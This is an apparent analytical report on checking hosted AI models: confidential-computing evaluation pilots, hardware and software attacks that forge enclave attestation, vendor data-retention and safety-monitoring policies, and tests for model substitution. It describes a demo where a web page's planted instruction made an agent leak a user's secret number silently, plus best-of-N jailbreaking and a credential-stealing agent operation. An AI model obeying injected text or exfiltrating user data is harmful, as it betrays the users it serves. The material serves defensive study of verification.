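| Model and questions secret? | Neither | Both | Both |

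The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the answers, and its own staff judged the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

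The AVERI pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor protected by TDX and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. It used Confidential Space, Google's service for running programs in enclaves. Google streamed the weights into the enclave at startup. Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through local connections rather than over a network.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. Their paper includes no measurements from the pilots and no scores. They found that the manual work of legal agreements and code review delayed the pilots more than computing did. Models too large for one machine will need clusters of linked enclaves, which they plan as their next step.

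### What AVERI had to take on trust

Google DeepMind's announcement says that Google "can cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private. The paper acknowledges three gaps that make this claim too strong.

Gemini's software includes proprietary operations, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have been too much work. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, and that the allow-list did not cover the rest. The local connections help, because hidden code that can communicate only with other programs in the enclave has no direct way to send data out, but this protection depends on the operating system enforcing the restriction.

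AVERI could not rebuild that operating system either. Google publishes its source and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce the same file.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Intel's and Nvidia's chips supply the underlying evidence, but AVERI relied on a statement from Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts.

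*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes another gap at a lower layer. Google publishes the boot firmware for its protected virtual machines as a compiled binary, without source code. The host also passes each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware. These tables can contain code that the operating system runs with access to private memory, and Google publishes no signed values to check them against. The essay concludes that Google could easily put a backdoor into any such machine, but gives no evidence that Google has done so.

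The pilots also don't show whether the model in the enclave was the one customers use. The paper describes no comparison between the two sets of weights. Testers would need that comparison if their results were meant to describe a product on sale.

All these gaps matter only if Google deliberately cheats. The pilots protect much better against accidents, such as test prompts that end up in a log and later in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. For a tester worried mainly about accidental leaks, the pilots are a large improvement over an ordinary API.

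### Attacks with a device on the memory

Even without those gaps, the guarantee would depend on the operator being unable to defeat the chip alone. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud operator and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers showed several ways an operator could do so without the maker's help.

Some attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker plugs in between the processor and a memory module. *TEE.fail*, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used one in October 2025 to observe data moving to and from DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains the weakness that *TEE.fail* exploited. On server chips, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore gradually learn which ciphertext stands for which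 value and use this to extract secrets.

The most valuable of those secrets is the key that signs attestation reports. According to the Ritual developer's essay, the equipment cost about $1,000, and the researchers forged an Intel report that passed at the highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's protection, so an attacker can run an AI model without an enclave while the customer's checks still succeed.

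*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device built from $159 of parts to change what is in memory, whereas TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. The attack works because the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. When the processor writes to memory, the device causes an error that makes the memory module discard the write, then blocks the error signal. The processor later reads the old value as if it were new.

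On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped the writes that clear a new page table, which lists the memory a virtual machine may use. Entries the attacker had prepared stayed in place and gave the attacker's own virtual machine access to any address. The attacker could then replace that machine's recorded measurement with the measurement of a trusted program, and the chip signed the false report. A tester would see a match and send its questions to a machine the attacker controls.

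In TDX's default mode, the attacker can also switch someone else's protected machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore everything afterwards. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The victim's attestation doesn't change. A stronger optional mode prevents this attack but not the forged measurement.

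### Attacks with software alone

An operator can attack some chips without opening the server. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that misdirects memory traffic while the server starts. The attack worked every time, gave the host full access to protected memory, and could forge attestation reports.

*Mior* (2026) gets similar results with a different method. While AMD's security processor sets up the table that records who owns each page of memory, the attacker redirects the processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The checks succeed, but the protections are never applied to the real table.

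*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to use software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing key on AMD's Milan server chips. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines using traces left in an AMD processor's cache.

Intel's chips can leak information through side channels too. Intel's notice *TDXRay* (2026) describes research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from the way a protected machine accessed memory. Intel advises developers to write software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This is awkward for language models, because the software that splits a prompt into tokens normally looks up each piece in a table, and where it looks depends on the text.

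Makers can often patch the flaws that allow attacks of this kind. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for one routing flaw, most of them from late 2025, and the lowest firmware version a customer should accept in an attestation report. The insurer has to keep raising that minimum, because an unpatched server still produces valid signatures. A stolen root secret is probably worse, because its holder may be able to sign reports for any firmware version.

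### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD treat the interposer attacks differently from software flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel, AMD and Arm all responded this way to Battering RAM, an earlier attack on older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD has made at least one exception. As an extra precaution, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for another attack that needs physical access.

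Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel's publicity gives this some support, since Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, writes that TDX aims to protect workloads even against "malicious insiders". The two Intel statements are compatible only if an insider attacks through software and never opens the server.

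Intel and AMD cannot easily repair the weakness in existing chips. The Hacker News reports that defending against Battering RAM would require redesigning memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* concludes that deterministic encryption can be fixed only in the processor's hardware. Servers in use today will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

Data centre security is the main defence against these physical attacks for now. *TEE Anchor* argues that machines in a cloud provider's data centre resist them better because the attacker has to install a device on the server. The Ritual developer says that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security, and that an attack there would involve several people who might reveal it.

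This defends well against strangers, but it depends on whoever employs the guards. The insurer or the tester fears an attack by the vendor, and in the pilots Google owned both the model and the building.

A dishonest vendor might not need to touch the server that customers use. An attestation report normally proves that a genuine chip signed it, but not where that chip is. The vendor could buy one server, extract its signing key in a laboratory and use the key to answer every customer's check while running the model on ordinary machines. The essay makes a similar point about Google Cloud. Its author could run Google's published firmware in a basement, and the Intel report would look the same as one from a Google data centre.

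SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research on a related weakness that lets attackers divert a connection from the server the customer checked to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp was among the systems affected.

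One remedy is a signed statement of who has custody of each chip. Intel has designed such an endorsement, and *TEE Anchor* proposes another. This would stop a stranger from posing as Google but would not protect against Google itself, because Google would be signing for its own machines.

### Moving the enclave to someone else's building

The vendor and the tester could instead use a cloud that neither of them owns. The vendor would then need help from the cloud's staff to read the questions, and the tester would need the same help to steal the weights. Attacks on that server would again require collusion, though between different parties from the ones Trask and colleagues had in mind. The tester would also have to make sure that the attestation report comes from a chip in that cloud, and custody statements would help with this.

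A neutral operator can still receive a government order. The essay notes that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. It speculates that chip makers keep copies of the root secrets. If they do, the government could open any enclave by issuing orders to both the maker and the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access as one way an interposer might reach a server.

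The insurer could instead put the enclave in its own data centre, as Nvidia's guide describes. The vendor sends the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a machine whose attestation matches. The insurer can then run a private model without sending any claims to the vendor.

This arrangement suits the insurer better than an enclave at the vendor, because the insurer controls the network. If the vendor's program tries to send a claim out, the insurer's firewall can block it, even if the chip has a flaw. The hardware here protects only the weights, and the vendor risks the insurer attaching a $159 device to the memory. A vendor may accept that risk for a small or old model, but seems less likely to accept it for its strongest ones.

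### Agents have to send data out

A triage model can work in an enclave that sends only its encrypted reply to the insurer, but an agent that searches the web or books a repair has to send information to others. Shiina and colleagues propose a rule for such agents, "Confine or Declare", and a system called CORDE that enforces it. Anything derived from a user's data stays in the enclave unless the system first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why.

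CORDE's software wraps each piece of user data in a container marked with the user's identity. A record naming the recipient goes into a log in a second enclave. The program can send the data only after the log confirms that record, and only to that recipient. If the log doesn't respond, the program can't send the data. A separate tool checks the agent's code for ways around this rule, such as writing to an outside file.

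The provider runs the log and might want to hide a record, so CORDE numbers each user's records in sequence. When a user asks for them, the log's enclave signs the latest number together with a fresh nonce from the user. If that number is 57, the user should receive records 1 to 57 and can detect whether any are missing or altered. To stop the provider from keeping two logs and showing the user the clean one, the user's software checks in advance which log the agent's enclave writes to.

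In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a reference number and told it to keep the number secret. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained a planted instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent sent it without telling the user. The log recorded the outgoing request, including the number. At the user's request, a second agent inside the enclave read the conversation and told the provider what had happened without revealing the number.

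CORDE gave the user evidence of that leak but didn't prevent it. Lampson thought the victim of a leak would usually lack such evidence. Guards and labels can block the message beforehand, and Shiina and colleagues recommend using CORDE alongside such controls.

Shiina and colleagues use a fairly mild threat model, in which the provider wants private data but avoids anything that could leave evidence or cause an error that users notice. A bolder provider could encrypt a user's data with its own key and declare the unreadable result, or hide the data in an innocent-looking message. They assume the provider won't do this, because the record would remain for later scrutiny. They also assume that the chip works and that someone competent has reviewed the software, and they leave out timing and other side channels. A provider with a stolen signing key could run a version that declares nothing.

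Declarations added little delay when Shiina and colleagues ran an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated shopping, music and other services. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Tasks averaged about 18.5 tool calls, and each declaration took 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services had a matching record.

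The model succeeded at only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, and running the model took nearly all the time. The same delay would be more noticeable with a faster model, since 0.8 seconds of declarations would add about 5% to a 15-second task.

The insurer's 5,000 claims a day, at 18.5 calls each, would produce about 93,000 log records. A program could check each record against the outgoing guard's rules and raise an alarm when a diagnosis appears, but the diagnosis would already have been sent. If the tools run on the insurer's side, it is better to put the guard in front of them and use the log for whatever the agent sends directly from the vendor's enclave.

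### Talaria splits the model between two machines

Keeping a large model in an enclave for each customer takes a lot of protected hardware. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, which runs only part of the work in an enclave. Operations that need the weights run on the vendor's ordinary graphics processors. Everything else, including the prompt, the reply and the model's memory of the conversation, stays in an enclave that the customer controls.

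The enclave has to send intermediate numbers to the vendor without revealing the text behind them, so it adds a random mask and later subtracts the mask's effect. Let E be the numbers for one token, W the vendor's weights and B a set of rows of numbers that both sides know. During set-up, the vendor calculates BW and gives it to the enclave. For each token, the enclave picks new secret random numbers r and sends

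Ê = E + rB.

The vendor returns ÊW, and the enclave computes

ÊW − r(BW) = EW,

which is the result it wanted.

Suppose E is (3, 5), W is the column (2, 1), B is the single row (1, 1) and r is 10. The vendor sees (13, 15) and returns 13 × 2 + 15 × 1 = 41. BW is 3, so the enclave subtracts 10 × 3 and gets 11, which equals 3 × 2 + 5 × 1.

In tests on four datasets, the best attack recovered an average of 97.6% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.34% with Talaria. On patient notes, recovery fell from 98.6% to 1.5%. Talaria did not change the model's answers, and it was faster than the other enclave-based methods in the comparison.

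The mask has a weakness that these tests don't seem to have covered. In the example, the vendor doesn't know r, but r adds the same amount to both numbers, so their difference is still 15 − 13 = 2, as in the original (3, 5). In general, if each token has d numbers and B has m rows, the vendor can calculate at least d − m combinations of the original numbers that the mask doesn't change. The vendor also knows the starting numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so it could probably identify many tokens by looking up these combinations. Huang and colleagues' proof of secrecy assumes that the mask changes every number independently, which rB doesn't do.

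Adding rows to B would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights. With one row, the enclave in the example can calculate only that the two weights add up to 3. If B also had the row (1, 0), the mask would cover both numbers completely, but the enclave could calculate that the first weight is 2 and the other is 1. Talaria keeps m below d to protect the weights, so part of every token stays exposed.

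Huang and colleagues also assume that the vendor follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees, and they exclude physical and side-channel attacks. The customer's enclave runs in the vendor's data centre, so a vendor that attached an interposer there could read the prompt without undoing the mask.

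## Vendor promises on data and model identity, and how far they can be checked

Most customers of hosted models don't use an enclave, so the vendor's terms determine what happens to the text they send. An insurer that vouches for its system has to separate what it can verify itself from what the vendor has told it.

Unlike a guarantee, which holds whatever the vendor does, a promise depends on the vendor keeping it. A promise is checkable if the other party would probably notice a breach. A breach that would save a vendor $1 million and cost it $20 million if discovered is profitable only when the chance of discovery is below 5%.

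| What the insurer wants to claim | What the claim depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis reaches the vendor | The insurer's message builder | Guarantee |
| No reply causes a payment above $500 | The insurer's guard | Guarantee |
| The vendor deletes the codes within 30 days | The vendor's terms | Promise |
| The vendor doesn't train on the codes | The vendor's terms | Promise |
| The vendor serves the model that the insurer tested | The vendor's terms | Promise, partly checkable |

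### Current terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), which excludes their content from these logs.

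ZDR doesn't cover every part of the API. The insurer could send each claim as an ordinary request under ZDR, but OpenAI's batch service, the obvious way to send a file of claims overnight, is not eligible and keeps data until the customer deletes it. The same is true of its evaluation service, which an outside tester might otherwise use. Even an eligible request may leave encrypted intermediate results in the prompt cache for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's version of ZDR may not cover data that other websites receive during a web search.

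In June 2026 Anthropic made an exception to zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company or its cloud partner keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. Customers with ZDR had to turn retention on to use these models.

The wording of this policy has since become looser. The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to see a conversation only if a flag indicated potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. It also said that their tools prevented copying and export. The current version allows human review only through "a controlled access path", with a flag for potential harm as one example, and doesn't mention the ban on copying. The June version allowed Anthropic to keep data beyond 30 days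 if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Now a flag from an automated system is enough. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but customers can hold the company to less than before.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions. An outside tester with 500 secret questions would likewise have to either expose them or forgo the test.

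### Why vendors want to look across requests

Both companies argue that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 78%. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect the repeated attempts.

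In other cases, each request looks innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later about remote access and security tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations, where an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Monitoring can also protect the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, and this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

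In an August 2026 risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. This is some evidence that Anthropic believed its safety argument.

Customers had strong reasons to object. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under rules about who may see certain records, and many told Anthropic that only their own staff could review flagged conversations. They also have to notify their clients and update contracts when they add a company that stores their data. Data the vendor stores could also be stolen, or a court could order the vendor to hand it over.

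### The court order of 2025

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI's notice *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the order also covered API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), and that the obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

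OpenAI therefore had to keep data from customers on its ordinary 30-day terms for longer than 30 days. The terms allowed this because they make an exception for legal requirements. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it never had their data.

An insurer can accurately tell its clients that the vendor has agreed to delete everything within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. If it says instead that "the vendor deletes everything within 30 days", it is promising something that neither company fully controls.

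### Monitoring data in the customer's own storage

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to detect patterns across requests without giving staff access to the content. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article from a consulting firm, reports that the rollout began on 22 September and summarises OpenAI's set-up guide:

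1. A classifier picks out a suspicious exchange, or the system selects one as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. Automated software examines related exchanges together.
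5. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as apparent child sexual abuse material and has staff review them, because US law requires it to report such material. The insurer's three codes cannot trigger this review. But if the insurer sent photographs of injuries, the classifier could flag a child's medical photograph by mistake, and an OpenAI reviewer could then see it.

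OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with advance written notice, and replace it with one of two arrangements. In the first, OpenAI itself stores encrypted content and allows human review only if the law requires it. In the second, called Safety Retention, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". The insurer would at least learn of the change, so it should decide in advance whether to stop sending claims if it receives notice.

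Within two weeks of OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar design called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data used for monitoring in the customer's cloud account. It gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready, and a public beta followed in November. When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Pogorelec, the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Ineligible customers are still subject to the 30-day policy.

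| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: 30-day retention | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Customer's cloud; flagged or sampled exchanges | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Customer's cloud |
| Human review by the vendor | None, apart from flagged images | Approved reviewers | None, with fully automated review on |
| Use for training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with explicit permission | None |

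In its September announcement, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A customer that turns on only customer-owned storage may not have the other two.

### Which parts a customer could check

If the records are stored in the insurer's own cloud account, the insurer can check part of the promise. The cloud provider can log every access, so the insurer can see when the vendor's software reads a record. If the software read records it had no reason to open, the insurer could investigate or cut off its access.

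These logs cover only the stored copy. The vendor's servers also hold the prompt in readable form while the model is answering it, and the monitoring software has to decrypt a record to analyse it. If the vendor made a second copy at either point, the insurer's logs would show nothing unusual. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it". Both companies promise that their employees can't see the data, but their monitoring works only if their systems can.

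When OpenAI announced its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check its central claim, that the software finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. OpenAI now has a technical white paper on the system, but a description of a design doesn't prove that the servers follow it. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers the architecture entirely feasible but also sees verification as the difficulty.

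An independent audit of each company's design would help, but neither had published one when DeepLearning.AI compared the two in late summer 2026. The head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, Tetali, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, enclaves and attestation can provide "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. If the monitoring software ran in an enclave, a customer could check which program decrypted its records, though the weaknesses of current chips would make that check less reliable.

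The customer also now has to store and protect up to 30 days of sensitive conversations, which it is not allowed to delete. Someone who sues the customer could demand them. By late summer, neither company had addressed whether someone who sues the vendor could obtain them too.

### Two disputes over unpublished research

Two disputes in 2026 show how little a customer can establish from outside when a vendor produces something that resembles the customer's own work.

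On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem but had not yet published. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

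Buckmaster's allegation could be true even if no one read the prompts, because someone at OpenAI could have heard about the method in conversation. OpenAI's denial also covers the prompts, but being right about them would not rule this out.

The other dispute is over a biology result that Anthropic announced in September. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a common gene-editing method. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had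 played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

In both cases, the researchers know what they sent and what the vendor later announced. The same announcement could result from an independent discovery, a rumour, an employee who read the prompts or a model trained on them. The access logs, the list of training data and the instructions that staff gave the agents would help separate these explanations, but the vendor holds all of them. An innocent vendor would also have trouble clearing itself, because outsiders cannot tell whether the logs it shows them are complete.

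Researchers can prepare for such a dispute by publishing a hash of a draft before they send it. The hash reveals nothing about the draft's contents, but it later lets them prove that they had the draft on that date. This would establish that they had the idea first, but not that anyone copied it.

They can also plant a marker, such as a random eight-digit number attached to an invented enzyme. If a later model supplies the number when someone asks about the enzyme, the text almost certainly reached the training data, because the chance of a lucky guess is one in 100 million. The researchers would still have to rule out a leak on their own side. If the model doesn't supply the number, they learn little, because a model may train on a document without memorising it. The test also can't detect whether an employee read the document, since reading it leaves no trace in the model. The insurer cannot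 use this method because its messages have no room for a marker.

### Why the served model has to be the tested one

The insurer's evidence that triage works comes from running the model on past claims, so it applies to today's claims only if the vendor still serves the same model or one that behaves almost identically. Some of OpenAI's model names include a date, such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", which identifies the version the customer should be getting, but the vendor controls which version its servers actually run.

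A vendor may change what it serves without meaning to deceive anyone, for example to fix a bug or to save memory by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It may also disclose a substitution, as Anthropic does with its default of switching to another Claude model after a safety refusal.

Substituting another model can change average accuracy by no more than the share of claims on which the two models disagree. Suppose the tested model was right on 96% of past claims, and a substitute decides 1% of them differently. The substitute's accuracy across all the past claims must then be between 95% and 97%. But a low rate of disagreement doesn't rule out rare, harmful behaviour. If the insurer handles 5,000 claims a day, a substitute that wrongly approves two of them for an accomplice differs on only 0.04%.

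### Comparing answers from outside

A customer without access to the vendor's servers can compare samples of answers. Suppose the tested model refers a certain borderline claim to an assessor with probability p, and the model behind the API does so with probability q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the customer needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

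answers from each. If p is 70% and q is 60%, that is about 350. If q is 69%, it is about 33,000.

A vendor can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If it sends one request in ten to the model that scores 60% and the rest to the model that scores 70%, the customer sees an average of 69% and needs 33,000 answers instead of 350 to detect the substitution.

Longer answers provide more evidence. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the task as a statistical comparison of two sets of texts. Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For example, "refer this claim" and "refer the claim" match in two places out of three. Let x stand for answers from a trusted copy of the model, y for answers from the API, and k for the number of matches. The test calculates

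average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, so the result is close to zero. A large result indicates that the sets came from different models.

This test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, watermarking and further training, using an average of 10 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints by chance, so most of these differences were probably real. The differences don't prove cheating, because a software bug can also change a model's answers.

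*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing methods against vendors that try to avoid detection. Methods that use only the text of the answers had trouble detecting quantized models and random substitution. A vendor that recognises test questions can also answer them with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one.

Log probabilities, which give the model's estimate of how likely each next token is, allow a more sensitive test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and compared its average log probability over time. This could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The test needs no trusted copy of the model, so it can be used on models with private weights. However, many vendors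 don't provide the log probabilities it requires.

### Tests that the vendor cannot recognise

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries look like ordinary use. The tester sends each prompt to the API once, generates many answers with a trusted local copy of the model, and scores all of them. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the local ones. Ranks that cluster at one end over many prompts indicate a different model. In the paper's experiments, the test detected substitutions better than earlier methods with the same number of queries. Because it needs a local copy, it works only for models with published weights.

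The insurer has an advantage here because its test questions can be identical to its real ones. The 1,000 dummy claims that pad each overnight batch could repeat code combinations the insurer recorded when it first tested the model, and the vendor could not tell them from real claims.

Suppose the original model disagrees with its own recorded answers 1% of the time because of its randomness, and a substitute disagrees 3% of the time. The insurer would expect about 10 disagreements a day from the original and 30 from the substitute. If it raises an alarm at 18 or more in a day, it has about a 99% chance of catching the substitute on the first day, and it gets about five false alarms a year. This test would not catch a substitute that differs on only a few chosen claims.

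The insurer could avoid this problem because its system has only 4,096 possible messages. It could ask the model about each one once, test the answers and store them in a table. It would then look up every decision in the table, so later changes to the model would not affect its decisions, and the vendor would see no more claims. This would not work for an insurer that sends invoices or claimants' own descriptions, because it cannot list every possible input, but it can still mix repeated cases into its daily traffic.

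The outside tester is in a weaker position because the vendor can recognise its account, and its questions don't look like ordinary traffic. It could send a set of non-secret prompts, ask several ordinary customers to send the same prompts from their own accounts, and compare the answers. That would expose a vendor that treats the tester's account differently, but not one that recognises the secret questions by their content.

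### Rechecking the computation

A stronger approach is to have the vendor supply evidence of how it computed each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server save a compact fingerprint of the model's largest internal values as it writes. A checker with the same weights later runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares the values, allowing for small differences between types of hardware. Checking is much faster than writing the answer because the checker can process all the tokens at once.

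The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while the raw numbers from Llama-3.1-8B take 262 kilobytes. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But it doesn't check how the server chose each token from the model's probabilities, so a vendor could run the right model and still steer its wording.

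*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a vendor is running the model it promised. The vendor and the checker agree on the random numbers used to choose each token, so the checker can predict almost every token that an honest server would produce. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost perfectly. A variant that also uses fingerprints of the model's internal activations needed only two tokens.

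The checker can repeat only a random sample of requests. If a vendor substitutes the model on 10% of requests, and the checker repeats 50 of the day's 5,000 at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 99.5%. The vendor must commit to its fingerprints before it learns which requests the checker will choose.

The insurer cannot check a private model itself, because it doesn't have the weights. An auditor working on the vendor's premises could, but would need to read the sampled prompts. The vendor could also publish a hash of the weights when an outsider first tests the model. The auditor would then confirm that the weights used in later checks have the same hash. This would link the test result to the model customers get, without revealing the weights to the outsider or the customers.

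## Certifying a system with a part outsiders cannot inspect

In certification, an outsider examines a system against set criteria and states how far others can rely on it. An auditor who confirms the hash of a vendor's weights is doing this on a small scale. The US government tried to certify whole computers for classified work in the 1980s and 1990s. Its evaluators had much more information than an insurer has about a hosted model, because they could demand design documents and question the developers. They still struggled, and some of their difficulties are worse when a model runs on its vendor's infrastructure.

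### Seven classes, and few systems at the top

The Orange Book, which also set limits on covert channels, sorted computers into seven classes, the lowest being D, for minimal protection. Systems in class B1 and above had to enforce the multilevel rules against reading up and writing down. A centre within the NSA ran the evaluations. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

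| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can open their files | 1 |
| C2 | A log of users' actions; new files contain no remains of deleted ones | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, using approved software, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

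The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to start there and move up. Few did, and four in five evaluations were at B1 or below. In the late 1980s the centre began promoting C2 instead, with the slogan "C2 by '92".

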